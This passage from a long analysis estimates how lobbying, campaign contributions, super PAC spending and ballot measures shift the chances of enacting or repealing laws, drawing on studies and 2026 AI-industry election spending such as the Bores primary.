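| Meng and Rode, opponents only, if they spent half | $350 million | at least −13 points | at least 3.7 |

The rate of 12 points looks high only because it does not account for diminishing returns. It is the sum of tiny changes from spending $100 million across more than 200 policies, and spending all the money on one policy would not produce the same result.

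The last row separates opponents from supporters. If supporters' lobbying made the bill more likely to pass, opponents' lobbying must have lowered its chances by at least 13 points, the net effect of both sides. EPIC's account suggests that opponents spent less than half the total, which would make their rate somewhat higher still.

Differences in spending and in the initial chance of passing explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Waxman-Markey attracted about 1,500 times as much money as Kang's average policy, and the estimated effect was about 240 times as large. The bill also started with a much better chance of passing. Most of Kang's policies had almost no chance, so opponents could not reduce it by much.

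The two estimates still differ, with $350 million of opposition lowering the bill's chances by 2.5 percentage points under Kang's formula and by at least 13 under Meng and Rode's estimate. Part of the gap could come from the number of separate groups lobbying. In Kang's model, the same money has more effect when several coalitions spend it, and splitting the $350 million equally among three would lower the bill's chances by 5.2 points. The unit of analysis may also matter, since the average effect was 0.14 points when Kang analyzed whole bills, compared with 0.05 for individual policies.

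The rest probably comes from using different information. Kang inferred companies' stakes and compared lobbying with many outcomes, while Meng and Rode measured the stakes directly and inferred effectiveness from spending on one bill. Both approaches fail if companies misjudge what lobbying achieves. For example, if lobbyists exaggerated their influence and companies overspent as a result, lobbying would look more effective than it is.

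Induced spending comes on top of what opponents would have spent anyway, so neither average is the right rate for it. Under Kang's formula, the first $100 million spent against a bill with a 55 percent chance of passing lowers that chance by 1.8 percentage points. If opponents have already spent $350 million, another $100 million lowers it by only 0.18 points. Meng and Rode also found diminishing returns, so an extra $100 million against Waxman-Markey would probably have lowered its chance by less than their average of 1.9 points.

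### Enactment and repeal

Both studies estimate the chance that a proposal becomes law. Neither separately estimates the chance that an existing law is repealed, so they are more informative about blocking than about repeal.

Of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007–2008, Kang found that only two became law in the next four years. Both were measures to prevent oil spills, which Congress passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. About two thirds never appeared in a bill again during those years. Blocking a proposal may therefore gain an industry much more than a two-year delay, although Congress can return to the same problem with a new proposal.

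About 16 percent of the policies in Kang's data would have loosened or repealed existing regulations, but Kang combined them with all the others when estimating the effect of money. The model treats an industry seeking repeal as a supporter of change, and supporters' money had less effect than opponents' money in the main results. If a repeal proposal has a 5 percent chance of passing, $100 million from one coalition raises that chance by about 0.13 percentage points, or about 0.25 points under the alternative formula. Both figures assume that lobbying affects the repeal of a regulation in the same way as the creation of a subsidy, which Kang didn't test.

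Waxman-Markey never took effect, so its history can't show how companies would have responded to it once it was established law. Some might have spent more against it once they had to buy permits. Others would have invested in cleaner equipment or held valuable permits, and would have lost money if the law were repealed.

After the climate bill failed, President Obama turned to the Environmental Protection Agency's existing powers. Meng argues that the next administration could dismantle his Clean Power Plan more easily because Congress had never passed legislation to support it.

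## Experiments and natural experiments on contributions and lobbying

Kang's estimates and Meng and Rode's depend on the assumption that companies choose the most profitable lobbying budget. A randomized experiment doesn't need that assumption, because researchers randomly choose which legislators receive a message or learn about a donation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives money to 50 of a legislature's 100 members. Forty of those 50 vote its way, compared with 20 of the other 50. The money may have caused the gap, or the company may have given to members who already agreed with it, in which case the gap would overstate the money's effect. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) points out that such comparisons can also understate the effect if donors concentrate on doubtful legislators. If the company had chosen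 the 50 recipients at random, the two groups would have been about equally friendly to it beforehand, and the gap would be a fair estimate of the money's effect.

Randomizing real contributions raises legal and practical problems. Researchers therefore randomize something smaller, such as the wording of an e-mail, or look for natural experiments, in which an event outside the donors' control substitutes for random assignment. They have used a very close election, a senator's departure and a court ruling in this way.

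### Access to congressional offices

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted more support in the US House for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked the offices of 191 representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor, to each meet with about a dozen CREDO members from the district. These members had all given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones. In each group, one randomly chosen office received an e-mail that described the visitors as local campaign donors. The other two received the same e-mail, except that it described the visitors as local constituents.

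| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting, but it more than tripled their chance of meeting someone senior. They met someone senior at 12 of the 64 offices that were told they were donors (19%) and at 7 of the other 127 (6%). Because these counts are small, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a simple calculation gives a plausible range of about 3 to 24 percentage points for the difference.

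The experiment varied what offices knew about the visitors, not whether the visitors had given money. Some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. But the e-mail didn't say that anyone had given to that particular representative, and Kalla and Broockman doubt that a large check handed over in person would have a smaller effect.

The results provide almost no evidence about policy. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine of the representatives, the same share of each group, cosponsored it during the study. The visitors were also people the offices had little other reason to see. A company the size of Meta can presumably meet a chief of staff already, so induced spending would probably buy it less additional access than the table suggests.

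*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) used freedom-of-information requests to test municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. Records requests don't take up politicians' time the way meetings do, which may explain why donors had no advantage here.

### What clients pay for a connection

Companies can also get access by hiring someone who has it. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studies former congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a connection but keeps the same skills and knowledge of government. Any sudden fall in the lobbyist's revenue should therefore reflect the value of the connection.

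When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer. This estimate comes from 88 lobbyists whose senators left between 1998 and 2008. Senators don't leave at random, so Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared these lobbyists with others whose former employers were in the same party and chamber but stayed in office. Revenue showed no clear downward trend before the departure, dropped within six months of it, and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

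The loss depended on the senator's power. It was 36 percent for lobbyists whose senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31 percent for the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senators served on neither committee had no statistically significant loss.

These results don't fit well with Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mainly supply expertise to legislators who already agree with them, because the lobbyists' expertise didn't change when the senator left. But revenue measures only what clients were willing to pay. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients got a return, and infer only that clients expected one.

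An industry can quickly turn induced spending into access because it can buy connections by hiring lobbyists who have them. The typical former staffer in the study worked on contracts worth $760,000 a year, so an extra $10 million a year would pay for all the contracts of about 13 such lobbyists. Later hires would add less if the industry had already hired people close to the most important committee members.

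### Randomized lobbying of state legislators

Daniel Bergan published an early randomized trial of lobbying in 2009. It tested how an e-mail campaign by constituents in New Hampshire affected legislators' votes. Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009) reprints his conclusion that such campaigns have a "substantial" effect.

Bergan and Rick Cole later ran a trial in Michigan that randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill. Contact raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points, according to the abstract reprinted by Washington Monthly. Bergan (2015) explains in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

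Twelve points is a large effect for a few phone calls, but it may not apply to Congress. The forum post *Writing Your Representatives* notes that federal representatives have far more constituents and receive more mail, so each message should have less influence. An AI safety fight would also differ from these trials if both sides organized calls to the same legislators.

Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. Camp and colleagues ran four trials of their own from 2016 to 2018 to test whether lobbyists can win support by providing expert information.

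In the first trial, a disabled veteran who regularly lobbied a Southern legislature briefed randomly chosen members in person on veterans' bills. Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. In the other three trials, professional lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state sent some legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Almost no legislators tweeted support, whether or not they had received the research.

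| Trial | Estimated effect of the lobbyist (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Education budget, 2016 | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| Education budget, 2017 | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |

The fourth trial produced no tweets in either group, so it has no meaningful range. All three ranges exclude an effect as large as the 12 points in Michigan, though the trials measured tweets and cosponsorships rather than votes.

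Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists, because the same briefings seemed to work when a nonpartisan legislative employee gave them. Members cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills in the employee's group, but by chance that group included more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the effect was 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is not statistically significant. The difference between the lobbyist and the employee is therefore less certain than the raw percentages suggest, although an earlier trial with the same employee found an effect of about 5 points.

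Where lobbying takes place may matter more than the information the lobbyist provides. In a trial by Grose and colleagues (2022), which Camp and colleagues also summarize, lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but had no such effect inside the capitol building.

The Northern trials also left out party leaders, and the last one left out important committee leaders too. These leaders decide which bills move forward. In one case, the lobbyist wouldn't risk having the leaders assigned to the group that received no lobbying. The trials are good evidence that sending information to ordinary legislators late in the process achieves little, but they provide no evidence about lobbying a committee chair to keep a bill from advancing.

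### Elections that a company's candidate barely wins

If contributions buy valuable favors, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it has funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this in a 2020 *Journal of Politics* study, which they describe in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo*. They used close elections, in which luck plays a large part in the result. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading because larger and more successful companies tend to back winners.

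The study covers nearly 3,000 companies and races for Congress, governor and state legislatures. On average, a narrow win by a candidate a company had donated to raised the company's share price by 0.05 percent, which was not statistically significant, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), an account of an earlier version of the study. The published version rules out an average effect above 0.3 percent of the company's value. A second test, which followed betting odds in 119 Senate races, also found no significant effect.

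The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion, so 0.3 percent of its value is $3 million. It gave only $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races. The study therefore rules out favors that would greatly raise a company's value, but it does not rule out very high returns on small contributions.

The study also can't rule out a sizable political influence over a single law. Suppose an AI safety law costs a company 2 percent of its value. Raising the chance of repeal by 15 percentage points would be worth 0.3 percent of its value (0.15 × 2), which is about the smallest effect the study can exclude. One more ally in office is very unlikely to raise the chance that much, but we can't tell from share prices whether the true figure is zero or several points.

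Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied special elections to Congress, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, and found a very different result. Companies that had funded narrow winners gained between 1.7 and 6.8 percent of their value relative to companies that had funded narrow losers. Other political news is less likely to move share prices around special elections because few other seats are at stake on the same day.

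Akey's estimates seem too large to be the effect of one politician. Even the lowest would make a single friendly member of Congress worth $1.7 billion to a company worth $100 billion. Akey also had few close special elections to study, whereas Fowler and colleagues had 18,744 races. Akey agrees that contributions of a few thousand dollars couldn't produce such gains and treats the contributions as a sign of a wider relationship, since companies in the data spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to a sitting member.

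Government contracts are a more plausible benefit. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) also used close elections and found that politically connected companies won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight. This fits the evidence that spending works best when companies seek narrow benefits, whereas repealing a safety law helps a whole industry.

None of these designs can detect influence that works through threats. If both candidates in a race fear an industry's money, both may support what it wants, and its share price won't depend on who wins. Kalla and Broockman compare counting only the money donors spend to judging the role of guns in robberies by how often robbers fire them. The crypto industry's Fairshake committee used its fund partly as a deterrent, so this limitation matters for AI policy.

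### Citizens United and the states

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that governments may not prohibit corporations and unions from spending money independently on elections. The ruling ended bans on corporate spending in about half the states. Researchers can use the other states, which had no such bans, to estimate what would have happened without the ruling.

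For example, if Republicans' share of seats had risen by eight points in the states that lost a ban and by five in the others, the estimated effect would be three points. This estimate is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the ruling. Republicans made large gains across the country in November 2010, and if the states that lost a ban were more susceptible to that swing, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the ruling.

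Studies disagree about whether bans on political spending affect who wins seats. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) estimated that the Citizens United ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house races by about four percentage points overall, and by ten or more in several states. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner (2014) examined state elections in the decades before the ruling and found that spending bans had little effect on which party won or how often incumbents were re-elected. These findings could both be right, because donors could get around the older bans by other routes, and super PACs appeared only in 2010.

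Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021) studied the effect on policy. They used the states without bans to project how policy in the other states would have developed if the bans had survived. After the ruling, the states that lost their bans adopted policies more favorable to corporations on issues that affect business broadly. Policies with little or no effect on corporations did not shift. A general move to the right would probably have changed those policies too, so the Republican wave is a less likely explanation, though this comparison can't exclude a swing confined to economic policy.

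Share prices appear to contradict this finding, but policy can move towards business without producing a visible gain for any particular donor. Fowler and colleagues found no benefit to companies when a candidate they had funded won, either before or after *Citizens United*. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined decisions on campaign finance rules that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and found no apparent effect on the value of the companies involved. However, a state policy that favors business in general helps companies whether or not they gave, and one additional ally rarely decides whether a state adopts it.

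The result on state policy comes closest to the quantity that matters for an AI safety law, because it covers everything from the money to the enacted policy, including the effect of threats. But it can't provide a rate per million dollars, because the ruling changed what corporations were allowed to spend, and some may have gained influence without spending anything. Gilens and colleagues also studied the overall direction of policy, not whether recently enacted laws survived.

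### From a meeting to a law

The experiments measure separate steps between spending and policy, and an effect on one step can shrink or grow at the next. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, a repeal bill needs 51 votes. Ten members are undecided, and each has an independent 40 percent chance of voting for repeal.

Suppose the industry gets constituents to contact all ten members, and that this adds 12 points to each member's chance of voting its way, as in Michigan. If it relies on donors instead, suppose that being a donor raises the chance of a senior meeting by 13 points, as in the CREDO experiment. No experiment has shown how much such a meeting changes a vote. If a meeting also added 12 points, which is probably generous, donor status would add about 1.6 points to each member's chance (0.13 × 0.12).

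| | Chance that each undecided member votes for repeal | Bill passes if it needs 5 of the 10 | Bill passes if it needs all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 40% | 37% | 0.01% |
| Access through donors | 41.6% | 41% | 0.02% |
| Contact from constituents | 52% | 67% | 0.14% |

The same campaign by constituents adds 30 percentage points when the vote is close and almost nothing when the bill is far behind. The figures in the table also apply only if the chamber votes. If there were only a 10 percent chance that leaders would allow a vote, and the campaign didn't change that, the 30 points would shrink to 3.

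The best causal evidence therefore covers the early steps, showing that donor status can improve access and that constituents can change state legislators' votes. The evidence is weakest on whether access changes votes and on how the decision to hold a vote at all is made, even though an industry that wants to block or repeal a rule may depend most on the people who make that decision.

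## Spending on elections and ballot measures

An industry that can't persuade sitting legislators can try to replace them. The possible gain is large, because party affected how House members voted far more than contributions did in Ansolabehere and colleagues' data. However, election money affects a law only if it wins enough votes to change who holds seats, the new members change the majority on the issue, and that majority reverses the law.

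### From an advertisement to a repeal

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an industry spends heavily in ten close races for a legislature that has enacted an AI safety law. Without the money, each race would be even, with a standard deviation of five points in the final margin. If the money moves the margin one point toward the candidate the industry supports, that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50 to 58 percent.

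| Link | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Money to votes | The margin moves one point in each of ten races | |
| Votes to seats | Each favored candidate's chance of winning rises by 8 points | 0.8 seats |
| Seats to a majority | In half the races, the two candidates would vote differently on the law | 0.4 votes |
| | Each extra vote has a 3 percent chance of creating a majority for reversal | 1.2 percent |
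| Majority to reversal | A majority raises the chance of reversal by 30 points | 0.36 points |

The result is about a third of a percentage point for ten races, but it is very uncertain. Doubling all of the last four assumptions would raise it to 5.8 points, and halving them all would lower it to 0.02 points.

In a safe seat where a candidate expects to win by 20 points, one more point of margin raises the chance of winning by less than 0.01 percentage points, although upsets are more common than this calculation implies.

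The third link depends on the size of the chamber and how evenly it is divided. After the 2026 midterms, Democrats had at least 228 House seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. Control takes 218, so no single race could have changed which party held the House. Colorado's Senate has only 35 members, so one seat there is much more likely to decide the fate of a state AI law.

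### How much campaigns move votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacted some voters by mail, by phone or in person and left a comparison group alone. The best estimate of this contact's effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

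Opposing campaigns can't have cancelled out the effect, because they didn't know which voters had received the message and so couldn't reply only to them. An industry might therefore gain nothing from such contact even if its opponents spent nothing.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the result largely to party labels. Most voters can choose a candidate by party, and by election day they have already heard any other information they care to remember. Contact months before the election sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect faded before they voted. A poll taken just after early campaigning can therefore overstate its effect on the vote.

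Kalla and Broockman found one main exception. Campaigns could persuade some voters when they worked hard to find people who would care about an opponent's unusually unpopular positions. The canvassing organization Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to identify such voters. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the organization's usual targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's (2017) summary for campaigns.

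In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) examined more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. One of their methods compared counties on either side of a boundary between television markets, where similar voters see different ads. They found that an extra airing had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the House and the Senate as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for offices such as state treasurer.

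The ads worked mainly by changing people's opinions of the candidates, with little sign that they changed which party's supporters turned out. That explains the pattern, because voters know less about a candidate for treasurer than about a candidate for president. But these are multiples of a small effect, so they don't mean a few million dollars will decide an ordinary House race.

Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries, where candidates are little known and voters can't choose by party label. Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

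AI money could plausibly have decided one close primary. Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported her leading by just over 1,000 votes. If the money switched slightly more than 500 votes from her opponent to her, it decided the race, at about $3,000 per switched vote. It is less clear that her progressive challenger would have voted differently on AI.

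### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates in 2026. Forty-one had won when NDTV Profit counted the results, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. These win rates don't measure how much influence either group had.

But a group can get a record like Leading the Future's without changing any results. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. If its spending had no effect, about 42 of the 48 would still be expected to win. If the spending raised the chances of the eight weaker candidates by ten points each, which would be an unusually large effect, the expected number of winners would rise by less than one.

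Most of the wins claimed by the crypto industry's Fairshake network came in races where its candidate was already the favorite. A spokesman claimed 86 winners in 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts 92 races and finds that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the other 18. Crypto super PACs had a similar overall record in 2024, when 53 of the 58 candidates they spent money on won seats in Congress (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

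Fairshake's candidates won ten of 18 races, about what would be expected if each had an even chance. With so few races, that result is consistent with an underlying win rate anywhere from about 31 to 78 percent. Even odds may also be the wrong baseline. If the candidates would have had a 40 percent chance on average without Fairshake's money, only about seven wins would be expected, and ten would be a good result. Testing whether the money helped requires knowing each candidate's chances before it arrived, or before anyone expected it.

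Counting dollars instead of candidates can mislead in the other direction. White calculates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates, but a few expensive races dominate that figure. The largest was in Ohio. Fairshake's Republican arm spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and the network took credit when he lost. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won.

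Brown lost the first race but won the second in the same state, even though more money was spent against him the second time. He had a different opponent in the second race, and Democrats did well across the country that year. The national swing probably explains more of the difference than the advertising does, which is also a reason to doubt that crypto money decided the first race.

Of the $48.5 million that crypto committees spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners, while Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. This difference fits the research on persuasion, but it is weak evidence because all three losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost heavily.

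Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee that the candidate will side with the funders on AI rules. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who ended up favoring state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, has called for federal guardrails.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

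Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI law. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target while he was running to succeed Jerrold Nadler in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. He wasn't close to being the frontrunner, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

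The prediction market Kalshi then gave Bores a 10 percent chance and Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 61 percent. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future went on to spend more than $8 million and ran ads attacking Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. It also reports that Lasher had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent.

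The attack also drew money to Bores's side, with groups that favor AI safety rules spending more than $19 million to support him. Over $13 million came from a committee in the Public First network, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people in the AI safety movement. Much of this money came late in the race.

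Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll. In May, polls showed a gap of four points or less, with him ahead in some. The day before the June primary, his chance of winning on Kalshi was 31 percent. He lost to Lasher by about four points, 35 percent to 39 percent.

Bores's defeat doesn't show that the $8 million spent against him caused his loss, or that the $19 million spent for him was ineffective. Suppose one analyst believes the attack cut his chances of winning from 45 percent to 31 percent, and another believes they would have been 31 percent without it. Both gave him a 69 percent chance of losing, so his defeat doesn't favor either view.

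The rise from 10 to 31 percent is slightly more informative. It makes it unlikely that the whole sequence of events (the attack, the press coverage and the money that came in response) hurt Bores badly. But other candidates' prospects changed over the same seven months, and his chances might have risen further without the ads. No one can separate the effect of the $8 million from that of the $19 million, because much of the second sum was a reaction to the first.

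Even if the attack did decide the race, it may not have changed a vote on AI. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sets of AI companies that he would not take direction from them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he then pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. But Congress lost a member who would have made AI his main subject. As in Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, the two men may differ more in the work they would put into the issue than in how they would vote.

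### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI money in 2026 range from about $50 million to well over $100 million, mostly because they were counted on different dates and include different groups and races. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives a figure for August, and *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives one for just after the election. Both figures come from the same tracker, which White runs.

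| Total | What it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million | Bores race, all AI-linked groups | Transformer, June |
| $21.3 million | Bores race, the two main networks | Sledge, October |
| $50.7 million | Primaries, the two main networks | Sledge, October |
| $55.5 million | Federal races so far, all AI-focused PACs | Arizona Capitol Times, August |
| $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats, all AI super PACs | Stan, November |
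| At least $117 million | Everything the two main networks spent on the midterms | NDTV Profit, November |

The last two rows differ by almost $40 million although they date from the same week. Leading the Future's spending may help explain the difference. The group spent at least $54 million in total, including about $27 million on primaries and, as Stan reports, about $10 million on the general election. Part of the remaining $17 million or so went to state races such as Donalds's, which a count of House and Senate seats leaves out. Public First's figure comes from the group itself and may include other activities.

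A separate sum of more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races by August, according to Arizona Capitol Times. That money may matter more to the survival of a state AI law than anything spent on Congress.

Spending totals also differ depending on whether they include related committees. Reports of AI money for Darline Graham, the Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lower figure counts only Leading the Future's Republican arm, while the higher one adds Building the Future, a new, closely linked super PAC. A researcher measuring opponents' spending has to trace such links, or the total will depend on how many committees the donors set up.

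### Money that groups never have to spend

A legislator may drop an AI bill because a super PAC could attack its sponsor, even if the super PAC never does. In Mother Jones' *How crypto billionaires are trying to buy a Senate seat in Alabama* (2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen calls crypto's fund a "looming threat (or reward)" for lawmakers. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI committees are also sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future signaled that politicians who push regulation without the industry's input would become targets, while Public First signaled that they would get support.

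One attack can influence many legislators, so deterring them may be much cheaper than winning seats. Suppose, for illustration, that sponsoring an AI bill carries a one-in-20 chance of provoking an attack, which would reduce the sponsor's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers that chance by half a point on average. A legislator who cares deeply about AI would accept that risk, but one choosing between an AI bill and a housing bill might pick housing.

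Deterrence should also work better for blocking a law than for reversing one, because frightened legislators avoid acting, and reversing a law requires them to act. Crypto companies wanted Congress to pass the Clarity Act, which would have loosened rules on their industry, but it failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 in September 2026, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. It failed even though the crypto super PAC Fairshake had by far the largest fund of any industry super PAC at the time.

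Supporters of an enacted law can also threaten legislators who would repeal it. The Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC backed by renewable energy companies, spent in 2026 against Republicans who had voted to repeal most of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and energy law. Its leader told Holzman, in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap*, that it was on track to win 12 or 13 of its 18 races and wanted other members of Congress to hear about it. The Democratic wave makes that win rate as hard to interpret as Fairshake's. The campaign came too late to prevent that repeal, but it could make legislators more cautious about voting for another.

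Good evidence of deterrence would have to come from what legislators do. A study could look at legislators who had sponsored AI bills before November 2025 and compare those who faced re-election with those who were retiring. If the attack on Bores deterred legislators, those facing re-election should have dropped the subject more often. Drafts that legislators requested and then abandoned would also be useful evidence, because deterrence mostly happens before a bill exists. A shortage of AI bills is weak evidence, because legislators may care more about other things. Statements from super PACs and their critics are also weak evidence, since both have reasons to make the threat sound powerful.

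The November results weakened the threat of industry spending. White argues that crypto's influence in Congress rests largely on fear of its dominance, and that the losses have reduced that fear. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear voters on AI more than pro-AI spending. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so industry support may have become a liability.

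Leading the Future also has less money to threaten with, having finished the election with just over $20 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The group's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

The threat of election spending remains, though, and Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028. Many members of Congress have safe seats and worry mainly about primaries, where advertising works better and where crypto money did reasonably well. Most of the AI groups' ads do not mention AI, so public hostility to AI doesn't necessarily make them less effective. Legislators may also remember that Leading the Future singled out one candidate as an example to others, and that he lost.

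### Ballot measures

In states where voters can enact or repeal a statute by initiative, an industry can spend money to win votes for its position without having to win seats or build a legislative majority. Ballot measures also carry no party label, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade voters in these contests.

Researchers have disagreed about whether spending helps supporters or opponents of a ballot measure more. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups were much better at defeating measures than at passing their own. That would be another form of status-quo bias, since voters who are unsure can vote no and keep the current law.

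Thomas Stratmann challenged this in 2006. He compared parts of California that had seen different amounts of television advertising about the same measures, and found that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from California initiatives between 1976 and 2004. They argued that supporters spend most when their measure is in trouble. After correcting for this, they found that each side's spending strongly helped its cause.

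If the later studies are right, an industry can use an initiative to undo a law as well as to defend against one. The best-known example is California's Proposition 22. A 2019 state law treated many drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft as employees. The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times what their opponents spent, on an initiative to exempt themselves, and 59 percent of voters approved it in November 2020.

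The result doesn't show how much of that 59 percent was due to the spending. Many voters used the services and may have preferred them as they were, and the companies could also campaign through their own apps. But the initiative exempted the industry less than a year after the law took effect, and it made the exemption hard to remove by requiring a seven-eighths vote of the legislature to amend it.

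A veto referendum is even quicker. In California, opponents of most new laws have 90 days after enactment to collect signatures from registered voters equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If they succeed, the law is on hold until the next statewide vote. The bail industry used this procedure against a 2018 law to end cash bail, and voters rejected the law in 2020, so it never took effect.

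Opponents can gain from a referendum even if they lose it. California banned most flavored tobacco products in 2020, and tobacco companies collected enough signatures to put the ban to a vote. Voters upheld it by a wide margin in November 2022, but the companies had gained almost two more years of sales.

An AI company that considered a referendum now would face a hostile electorate. Voters sided against AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan. If the company expected to lose by 20 points, with a standard deviation of eight points, advertising that closed the gap by four points would raise its chance of overturning the law from 0.6 to 2.3 percent. If the petition suspended the law for two years, the public would lose two years of protection over a ten-year period. A 2.3 percent chance of losing the other eight years would add an expected loss of only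 0.18 years. Nearly all the damage would therefore come from the petition, whatever the company then spent on advertising.

Opponents can't challenge every AI law through a ballot measure. New York has neither the initiative nor the veto referendum for state laws, so opponents of the RAISE Act have to go through the legislature, Congress or the courts.

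## How much spending a policy win causes

Converting spending into probability requires an estimate of how much opponents spent because a law passed. Disclosure reports can't provide it, because they don't show what opponents would have spent if the law had failed.

### From total spending to induced spending

Imagine that technology companies spend $20 million fighting a state's new AI law in the two years after it passes. The total overstates what the law caused for three reasons:

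- The companies had already planned some of the spending. They had set aside $9 million for AI policy in that state whether or not the bill passed.
- They moved some of the money from other issues. They took $5 million from campaigns against AI bills in other states, so opposition there fell by the same amount.
- They aimed the rest at several laws at once. The last $6 million paid for a campaign for a federal statute that would override this law and two similar ones. An equal division attributes $2 million to each.

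The law has then added $2 million to the total opposition to AI rules, a tenth of what the companies spent. Someone who cares only about this law should also count the $5 million from other states, for a total of $7 million, because that money is new opposition to this law.

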